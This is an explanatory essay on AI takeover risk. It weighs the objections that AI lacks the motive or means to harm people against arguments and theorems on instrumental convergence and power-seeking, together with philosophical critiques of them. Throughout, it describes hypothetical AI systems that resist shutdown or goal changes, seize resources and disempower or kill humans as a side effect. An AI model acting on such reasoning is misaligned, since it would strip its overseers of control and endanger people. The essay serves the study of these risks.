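# Why AI systems' motives for harming humans are hard to predict, and the objection that a chatbot could only "chat us to death"

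## The two objections: no motive and no means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Some AI researchers treat it as a serious danger, and others dismiss it as science fiction. The sceptics tend to raise two objections. The motive objection is that nobody has given a believable reason why a machine would harm people. The means objection is that a system that only produces text has no way to harm them, often shortened to the claim that a chatbot could at worst "chat us to death".

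Either objection would be enough to block a takeover if it held, so anyone who takes the danger seriously has to answer both.

### Language models, agents and goals

Most of the current argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, building a reply piece by piece. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings inside the model, which a training procedure sets automatically. The procedure compares the model's predictions with real writing, adjusts the settings to make the real next word slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

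That produces a good predictor of text, but not yet a helpful assistant. Spencer Greenberg described the later stages of training in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. Developers write examples of good answers and train the model on them. They also ask people which of two answers they prefer, and may train another program to predict those preferences and use its scores for further training. Soares added a newer stage, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning about a problem, such as one in maths, and training reinforces whatever reasoning reached the right answer. Programmers don't write a goal into the model at any stage. They choose what to reward, and training adjusts the model's settings accordingly.

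A language model on its own answers and stops. It becomes an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, when developers connect it to tools. To find out why a company's website is slow, for example, software gives the model a list of commands it may use. When the model writes a command, the software runs it on a real computer and adds the result to the model's text. The model then writes another command, and so on until the job is finished or someone stops it. The model still produces only text, but some of that text now starts programs, sends messages or spends money. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), unpredictability matters more once systems act in this way, and a system's goals may come directly from its training objective or may arise in the system itself, with only an indirect link to that objective.

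In this debate, a system can have a "goal" without having feelings. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and critic of takeover scenarios, explains purpose in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) as control guided by "discrepancies between its current state and a goal state". Under this definition, a thermostat has a goal. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. In Greenberg's example, an AI is given a scientific question to answer. Answering it is the final goal, but the AI may also adopt the instrumental goal of gathering resources, because studies need them, although nobody mentioned resources.

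### The motive objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and at the time Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Why would a sentient AI want to take over the world? "It wouldn't," they answered. Pinker's essay of the same year runs on similar lines, and the two together give this argument:

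1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Humans want to survive, dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection built those drives into them.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection. People design and test them for purposes that people choose.
4. So an AI system, however intelligent, will have no drive to survive or dominate unless someone builds one in.
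5. A system without such a drive has no reason to take control from people or to harm them.
6. Therefore a takeover by AI is not something to expect.

LeCun and Zador use examples from animals to argue that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. Among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Pinker makes a similar point in a newspaper essay, writing that an intelligence that people designed "needn't be saddled with ruthless megalomania".

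People who worry about takeover already accept what the elephants show, that intelligence can exist without ambition. They start from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. LeCun and Pinker infer from this shared premise that a clever machine will not be power-hungry by default, and their opponents infer that it will not be kind by default. Both inferences seem right, but they don't settle which goals a trained system ends up with, or whether step 5 is true, since a system might take control of things as a means to some unrelated end.

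Pinker considers a machine that is given the job of maintaining the water level behind a dam and floods a town because its goal doesn't mention the people there. He thinks such stories refute themselves. They need engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it. They also need a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant, even though working out what a speaker means is part of being intelligent. The point about understanding is fair, and current language models are rather good at it. But Pinker himself insists on separating beliefs from desires, and a system can know what its makers wanted while pursuing something else, just as a tax adviser can know exactly what the legislature intended and still help clients get around it. His point about testing is stronger, though how much stronger depends on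 whether tests reveal what a system will do once it has real power.

The strongest recent version of the no-motive objection comes from the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026). Boudry thinks the word "goal" has misled people. In his view, evolved creatures have fixed drives that hold in every context and are tied to a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, whereas the "goals" of software are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. A deployed language model that is left alone will sit idle indefinitely. Boudry treats deception the same way. A moth with false eyes on its wings really does deceive, even though it doesn't know what it is doing, because its genes spread when the trick works. A deployed language model only appears to deceive, because nothing about its future depends on whether it fools anyone.

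A narrow goal can be enough to keep an agent going when it is halfway through a long task, though Boudry is right that an idle language model does nothing. Whether deception is real or only apparent also matters less to the person it misleads, and Boudry grants that the appearance alone can be worrying.

Boudry makes a larger concession in the same essay. He accepts that natural selection "in the wild" could give AI systems drives of their own, including self-preservation, after enough rounds of copying and competition, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He and Simon Friederich had examined the evolutionary argument at length in *The Selfish Machine*. The sociologist Ellis Cashmore (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, an October article for the magazine Fair Observer. Cashmore thinks people imagine a machine uprising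 because they credit machines with human emotions and drives. But a lifeform can survive without consciously wanting to, so an unfeeling system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency toward self-preservation. For both writers, then, step 3 is true now, while people decide which systems get copied, but it could stop being true.

### The means objection

The means objection is simpler. A language model emits text, text has no physical effect until a person or a machine acts on it, and people can decline to act. In steps:

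1. A language model's only output is text.
2. Text harms nobody physically unless a person or a machine carries out what it says.
3. People decide whether to carry it out, and which machines to connect.
4. Therefore a language model cannot cause a catastrophe by itself.

Pinker anticipated this argument when he wrote that even an AI with a will to power would, without human cooperation, remain "an impotent brain in a vat". The economics writer Noah Smith applied it to chatbots in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), but later changed his mind. The argument depends on its third step, which agents weaken because an agent is a language model whose text a machine carries out without asking a person each time.

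### Three claims inside the motive objection

People who raise the motive objection often conflate three claims that need separate answers: that no one can name a motive, that a harmful motive is unlikely, and that harm requires a motive. For example, someone who says "Why would it want to? It wouldn't" moves from the first claim to the second without giving a reason.

Even if forecasters cannot name a future AI system's motive in advance, less follows from this than it seems to. A club player facing a strong chess program can be nearly certain that it will win without knowing what it will play on move 20.

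Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, worked through the puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, using the world champion Garry Kasparov in place of the program. Someone who can't guess any of Kasparov's moves can still believe he is the better player, because that belief means expecting the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. In Yudkowsky's more everyday example, a visitor to a strange city whose friend is driving to the airport can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns.

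Suppose the program has three reasonable moves at each of 40 turns. It then has 3^40 possible sequences of moves, about 12 billion billion, so the chance of predicting the exact sequence is practically zero. But if nearly all the sequences end in a win, we can still safely predict that the program will win.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the same observation about the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, and tries to generalize it into a proof. He argues that anyone who could predict every decision of a system smarter than any human could also make those decisions, and would therefore be just as smart, which is a contradiction. The proof is loose, since a person might, for instance, predict the decisions by running a copy of the system, but it makes it plausible that nobody could reliably predict them by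 thought alone.

But the chess analogy is limited, because in chess everybody knows the goal. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals", while Yampolskiy allows that the designers of a real-world system may not know its overall goal precisely. Without that knowledge, competence supports only the prediction that the system will tend to achieve its goal, whatever that is, and the goal might be harmless. In chess, one player's win is also the other's loss, whereas a machine's goal need not be at anyone's expense. So the analogy shows that one can predict an outcome without knowing the exact plan, but it cannot show that the outcome will be bad.

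Answering the no-motive objection takes some other argument, and the obvious candidate is that many different goals lead to similar conduct. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital, a website about AI alignment, in which someone finds an alien machine full of superconducting cables. The finder could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, applies similar reasoning to AI systems. If the thesis is true, an AI system's motive can be described in general terms even when its final goal is unknown. What AI agents have done in tests and in the world is more direct evidence, since a motive that has already appeared can be named.

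The probability of harm from a system with an unknown goal is a sum over the goals it might have, written g₁, g₂ and so on:

P(harm) = P(g₁) × P(harm | g₁) + P(g₂) × P(harm | g₂) + …

If an AI system could have any one of 100 goals, each with a probability of 1%, nobody can name its motive with any confidence. If 60 of those goals would each lead to harm half the time, and the rest never would, the probability of harm is 30%. If only two of them would, it is 1%. The motive is equally uncertain in both cases, so that uncertainty alone is no reason to feel either reassured or alarmed.

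Anyone who says a harmful motive is unlikely is claiming that an AI's goals will probably be safe. This is a substantial claim, and the orthogonality thesis does not refute it. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* distinguishes a modest reading of that thesis from a strong one. On the modest reading, a capable AI will not necessarily behave well, so developers should work on both capability and good behaviour. The strong reading wrongly treats an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which allow humans to survive, and concludes that a powerful AI will very probably be destructive. Training in fact favours some goals heavily over others. Whether it favours safe ones depends on how training works, and the evidence includes its results so far, such as cases where narrow training changed a model's behaviour broadly.

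The remaining claim, that harm requires a wish to do harm, is false as a general statement. A factory can poison a river without anyone wanting to kill the fish, and Boudry remarks that a virus may not "want" to kill anybody and can still wreak havoc. Pinker's dam would also drown people without malice; he doubts that anyone would build it, but that is a separate objection. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares compares humanity to ants under a skyscraper, killed as a side effect of construction that had nothing to do with them. His essay *But why would the AI kill us?* addresses the harder question of whether an AI that is indifferent to people might leave them alone. Accidents, human misuse and the combined effect of many systems are also relevant to the claim, because they may involve no hostile AI at all.

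## Why systems with different goals might take the same harmful steps

Sceptics argue that a system without a built-in drive to survive or dominate has no reason to take control from people. The standard reply is that almost any other goal could give it one. For example, a machine whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games once it is off. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro generalised this point, arguing that advanced AI systems of nearly any design would tend to protect themselves and their goals, improve themselves and gather resources. Philosophers and computer scientists have since refined the argument, turned parts of it into theorems and challenged it on several grounds.

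### Final goals and the means to them

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the argument its usual form by combining the orthogonality thesis, about final goals, with the instrumental convergence thesis, about means. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner can use that skill for almost any goal, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

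A very intelligent system could still have a goal that seems silly. Bostrom illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. That may make him irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, which is the ability that matters for predicting what a powerful system will bring about.

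Bostrom uses the idea of instrumental convergence to predict that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate aims if those aims help with a wide range of final goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these aims to refuelling, which almost all drivers do whatever their destination.

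Omohundro called such aims "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People with all sorts of goals file tax returns to stay out of trouble, yet nobody has a drive to file one. An instrumental goal doesn't depend on any urge, so a machine could have one even though LeCun and Pinker are right that machines lack the urges that evolution gave to animals.

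Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. It therefore has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own existence.

An agent also has a reason to preserve its final goal, because it will judge any proposed change by the goal it has now. A system that calculates digits of π can expect to produce fewer digits if engineers give it another task, so it has a reason to stop them. Bostrom thinks this aim may be more basic than survival for software, because a program loses little when it stops running if it leaves behind a copy with the same goal. He also lists exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself a new final goal of honouring its agreements, in a way that others can check, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise.

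Self-improvement helps an agent pursue its goals because better reasoning leads to better decisions, and better technology lets it get more of what it wants from the same materials. But improvement takes resources, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less use for its brain and digests part of it.

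Resources such as energy, matter and computing power are useful for making nearly anything, and also for backups and defences. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead a system to seek them. A system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, count them again to be surer that there are 32, then test whether they meet the specification, then check the testing equipment. Each check raises the probability of success by a little less than the one before. If checking has no downside for the system and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

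In the more famous paperclip example, which has no upper limit, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human at nearly everything) has the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off or give it a more sensible goal, and either would reduce the number of paperclips. Their bodies also contain matter it could use. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources". So the system has a reason to remove people even if it has nothing against them. It might cooperate with them for years, as long as that yielded more paperclips, and stop once it expected to make more without them. Bostrom uses this harmless-sounding goal as an illustration, not a forecast, and calculating the digits of π would serve just as well.

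### A model of an agent that takes what it can use

Intuitive arguments of this kind leave room for doubt about what exactly they assume. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, therefore built a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and an action may use up resources or produce them. The agent gives each region's final state a score and adds up the scores:

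U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is how much the agent values that state. The agent picks the strategy with the highest total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it uses and yields some extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it achieve something better elsewhere than it otherwise could. They prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. The proof is short, and they say that readers who already accept Omohundro's argument will find it trivial.

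The next theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, and it implies that a little concern for the inhabitants isn't enough to protect them. Let Δ be the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst states of the region. If the region's resources would raise the agent's total score elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal strategy still draws on them. For example, an agent that rates the best state of a valley 5 points above the worst will exploit the valley if doing so is worth 8 points elsewhere.

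An AI can harm people whether it is indifferent to their part of the world or cares about it in the wrong way, as a toy model called the Bit Universe illustrates. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which ruins it permanently and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip another digit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions count for more than in others. If 1s in the human region count for nothing, the agent burns all or nearly all of that region's digits, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. If they count for something, it turns the digits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most a single 0. In both cases, people who liked some other pattern of 0s and 1s lose it.

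In this model, the agent trades only while trade gets it more than taking things by force would, so its behaviour depends on how powerful it is. This weakens an earlier suggestion by other writers that powerful systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals.

The paper acknowledges the model's limits. The agent maximizes its score perfectly, which no real system can do, and it exists outside the universe it acts on. The model can represent the agent's death only with a special rule that takes away its actions. The model also doesn't specify the scores, and the result for people depends heavily on which scores are chosen.

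### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) considered all possible goals together in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to clarify the disagreement between Omohundro's side and sceptics such as LeCun and Zador. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In this model, an agent moves between states, and each state has a reward. A rule for choosing moves is optimal if no other rule collects more reward over time.

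They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, where the average covers many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state from which the agent can choose the better of two dead ends has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

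Their main results concern which moves are optimal for most reward functions. One result covers an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward and can never leave shutdown once it enters that state. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, whereas a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. So it is usually better not to die at once, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's real score.

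The proof works by swapping the values of outcomes. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, S, while staying on lets the system choose among A, B and C. We can assign four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, to these outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown is best in the six where S gets the 10, and staying on is best in the other 18. Swapping the values of S and A turns any arrangement that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If we draw the four values independently from one continuous distribution, all the orders are equally likely, so the probability that staying on is best is 18/24, or 3/4.

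This figure assumes that we know nothing about the system's goals. Now let training make half of all systems value shutdown most, and leave the goals of the other half random. The probability that staying on is best becomes

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375

or 37.5%. More generally, if a share p of systems value shutdown most and staying on offers n outcomes, the probability is (1 − p) × n/(n + 1). Raising n from three to three million brings it closer to 1 − p but never above it. If training succeeded with 99% of systems, at most 1% would do better by staying on, however many options they had. Training can also push the other way. If half of all systems most valued finishing some long task that requires staying on, and the rest had random goals, the figure would be 0.5 + 0.375, or 87.5%.

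So the result depends on which goals are likely, which the theorem can't establish, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They use "most" to count every rearrangement of the rewards once, although designers are more likely to specify some than others, and usually try to specify good ones. They suspect that good ones may be hard to specify, but don't prove it. They give an example in which the move that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. They also warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

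### Whether counting outcomes predicts anything

The philosopher David Thorstad extends this point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Shutdown is the best outcome in fewer cases than A, B and C combined because the model represents it as a single state. Thorstad imagines designers replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that a system can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. With nine Dreamland states against A, B and C, Dreamland would contain the best outcome in 9/12 of cases, again 3/4. By the same reasoning as before, we would have to predict that most systems will enter Dreamland and stay there.

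Defenders of the theorem could answer that a sophisticated system would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that the answer gives up the method of counting states, and with it the conclusion about shutdown. If defenders accept the strange prediction instead, they would have an easy way to make AI safe.

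The objection seriously weakens the counting argument, but it does much less damage to Bostrom's informal argument, which never relied on the number of states. A place is useful to a system only if it serves the goals the system actually has. A system that calculates digits of π gets no digits in Dreamland, however many rooms there are.

Thorstad also objects that the value the agent puts on the human region comes from outside the Bit Universe model, so we shouldn't assume it will be low, and designers could simply set it high. He is right that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low value. But developers can't simply set it high in the systems they build now, because nobody writes a language model's goals into it, and there is no single number for concern about people that an engineer could raise.

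Thorstad also thinks the theorems leave out morality. Someone who meets an old lady might help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the values a decent person assigns to these four acts, most of the arrangements would favor something other than helping, but nobody concludes from this that a decent person will probably harm her. Thorstad adds that existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgments, so it is hard to assume that a superintelligent one would fail to see what is wrong with disempowering humanity. This is good evidence that such a system would understand morality, but weaker evidence that it would be motivated by it.

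### Whether something useful is worth pursuing

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom reasons that if certain things would be useful to an agent, the agent will probably pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many aims, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way and enhance its own intelligence.

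Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent has random desires, and works out which choices those desires would make rational. In a single decision between two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other.

This is consistent with the example above, where staying on wins 3/4 of the time, because there the system can stay on and then choose the best of three outcomes. If staying on instead led to A, B or C at random, with equal chances and no further say for the system, its value would be the average of three random numbers. For a symmetric distribution, that average is just as likely to fall below a fourth number as above it, so staying on would win only half the time. Having more possible futures gives an agent an advantage only if it can choose between them.

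Gallow does find that, when there are three or more options, an agent with random desires is biased towards acts whose results are more certain. The effect can be small, as in one illustration where the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. In sequences of decisions, the agent is also biased towards acts that leave more choices for later and towards preserving its desires. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. Protecting the life of a new and disruptive agent might even leave more to chance than ending that life. Gallow concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

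This is a fair verdict on agents with random desires, but it is less informative about a system with open-ended aims and easy ways to take control. The drawbacks that keep Gallow from chasing a fortune might be small for that system. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems right, and it means that convergence arguments require evidence about particular kinds of goals.

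An agent can also pursue power without pursuing enough of it to cause a disaster. Thorstad wants to be paid every month, and money is a form of power. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A prediction of takeover requires agents that want power so strongly, or care about people so little, that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Such restraint depends on how much they value that welfare compared with what they would gain, as in the valley example. It also depends on whether rivals can fight back, which humanity might be unable to do against a much more capable system.

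A more technical worry is that anyone who says that money or survival promotes nearly every goal needs to explain what promoting a goal means. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither can support the dangerous version of the thesis. But we can make particular predictions without a general account. For example, a machine calculating digits of π will clearly calculate fewer if it is switched off.

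### Whether an intelligent system would reconsider its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that a superintelligence would go on making paperclips. They say the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do and more, while the orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving given ends. They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reason about ethics, so a system that had it could see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and could change its goal.

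Müller and Cannon use the example of a superintelligent system that plays Go. In the usual stories, it works out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Yet it never seems to realize that killing all humans would be bad, or that it is better to keep promises. They find it arbitrary to assume that the system could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

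The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system can have all of these thoughts but won't accept them all as true. If the only standard it applies is the number of games it wins, then "bad" means fewer wins, and killing everyone isn't bad in that sense. People could define the word differently, for example as more violations of the Ten Commandments. The system could then agree that killing everyone is bad and still go ahead, because it isn't trying to avoid such violations.

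The same reply applies when a system reflects on its goals. If a paperclip maximizer evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it judges by the number of paperclips that would result, so it should usually keep its current goal. Häggström allows for strange exceptions. A stronger system might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer switches to preserving ecosystems, and offer 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap the size of a Swedish mountain, if it does. The maximizer would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

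Häggström admits that the reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination a tall order but doesn't rule it out. Even then, humans might not survive, since the true morality might recommend replacing people with something that experiences more pleasure.

A weakness that matters more for actual machines is the assumption that they have stable final goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips. He concedes that this is somewhat circular, because it takes stable final goals for granted. He also remarks that humans may have no clear final goals, which is why they drift and change their minds. A trained AI system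 might resemble humans in this respect, which would make its conduct harder to predict than a maximizer's, though not necessarily safer. So Häggström's reply defeats the claim that intelligence by itself would correct a bad goal, but it doesn't establish whether real systems have fixed goals.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who gives up marathon running on Tuesday isn't irrational for skipping a training run on Wednesday, because they no longer have the goal of running a marathon. Similarly, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby neglect the means to any goal it still has.

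In an online discussion of the paper, one participant replied that developers will probably build systems that judge the whole future by their present values. Such a system maximizes the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is what the system values today. It would count a later change in its goals as bad, and preventing that change would serve its present values. If this is correct, the timing problem counts against a general claim about rationality, but the practical prediction still holds for systems with goals of this form.

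### How hard a real system would push

Jason Crawford (2023), in an essay for the blog The Roots of Progress, argues that a plan for fetching coffee need not include personal security measures, let alone world domination, even though a dead robot can't fetch the coffee. He thinks an innocent goal becomes dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimize, as when a system keeps checking its 32 paperclips forever. In another standard example, from Arbital, a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed builds a fortress around the button and uses up the energy of another star to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Crawford argues that no business would want such a machine, because the return on investment would be terrible. In his view, the systems that people have an incentive to build will take costs into account, and a real paperclip factory would aim for a profit and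 avoid flooding the market.

This is a good answer to the 32 paperclips example, in which Bostrom assumed that the extra checks had no downside for the system. But profit has no natural stopping point. A system that maximized a company's profits would leave the distant stars alone while they were expensive to reach, yet it would still have a reason to gain money and influence wherever it easily could, and to prevent anyone from closing the company down. Weighing the downsides of its actions would restrain the system from harming people only to the extent that its goals counted that harm as a downside.

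Limiting how hard a system tries is more promising, and Crawford recommends it. One version asks the system for any plan that is good enough instead of the best one. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, more powerful system that tries as hard as possible would be a very reliable way to get a good enough result. Crawford dismisses this as speculation on top of speculation. That is true of it as a forecast, but it has more force as a warning to designers that limiting one system's effort may not limit the effort of the systems it creates.

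Crawford also complained in 2023 that there was hardly any evidence of power-seeking outside thought experiments. In the best-known example, AI players in a hide-and-seek game learned to lock away ramps and boxes, but only after their opponents had begun to use them. Researchers have since run more direct tests on AI agents.

### When the argument applies

With the critics' corrections built in, the answer to the motive objection looks like this:

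1. A system plans ahead and chooses its actions for their expected results.
2. It has goals that it could serve better with more time, control or resources.
3. People's interests carry too little weight among its goals to outweigh that gain.
4. It expects that taking control, or resisting correction, would succeed and would cost less than it gains.
5. So it has a reason to take control from people or to resist them, whether or not anyone built in a drive to do so.

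If this argument is sound, a system can have a reason to take control even without a drive to dominate, which LeCun and Pinker deny.

Each of the first four conditions can fail. A chatbot that answers one question and stops may not meet the first. A system that has to deliver milk quickly doesn't meet the second, and one with Thorstad's scruples doesn't meet the third. A system no stronger than the people around it may not meet the fourth, and may do better by trading with them. As AI agents become more capable and take on longer tasks, they will probably meet the first condition more often, and the fourth may also become easier to meet. The second and third depend on what goals training produces, and none of these theorems models training.

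## Whether an indifferent AI would leave people alone

An AI system could take control of the world for reasons unrelated to people and then ignore them, as people ignore most insects in a forest. So a sceptic who accepts instrumental convergence can still ask why a takeover would kill anyone.

Whether an indifferent AI would leave people alone depends on which of three outcomes we mean: everyone dies, a large part of humanity dies, or nearly everyone lives on, perhaps in comfort, but with no say over the future. For example, the amount of sunlight Earth uses matters to whether people could survive for centuries alongside an AI, but hardly matters to how many would die in its first month in power.

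### Why an AI might not ignore people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Living things contain energy that such a system could use for something else. The Sun holds far more, but the system can take both, as long as harvesting life on Earth yields more energy than it uses. If the system surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth freezes even if the system does nothing to the people on it.

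People might also interfere. Human weapons might pose little threat to a superintelligence, but people who have built one could build another, which might be a serious rival. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Instrumental Convergence* that this gives the system a deadline it doesn't control, so even a young AI might have to act early. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them all indefinitely while some tried to outwit it.

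A commenter on Soares's essay disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what the person's own body uses. If that is right, the threat of a rival gives a well-established AI a reason to control people but not to kill them. An AI that had just escaped its developers wouldn't have the guards yet.

Soares expects that being useful to an AI would protect people only for a while. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

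### The price of sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky calculated what this would cost them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the planet's own radius, R. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². So Earth's share is

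πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up that fraction of its energy.

For Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily afford to, but he would have to want to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more things to buy than that. Similarly, a system that doesn't care about people has no reason to give up even a small fraction of its resources for them.

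Keeping people alive could take very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky uses this figure to show that the size of the solar system doesn't determine whether an AI would keep people alive. A fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth would be enough, but an AI that didn't want to keep people alive wouldn't do it even if it had a whole galaxy to spare.

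### Whether a slight concern would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI might well care a little about people. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against people would determine whether the AI killed them.

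Christiano points out that most societies would spend more than $100, about a trillionth of humanity's yearly income, on odd causes such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AI preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways a system could end up caring slightly about the civilization that created it.

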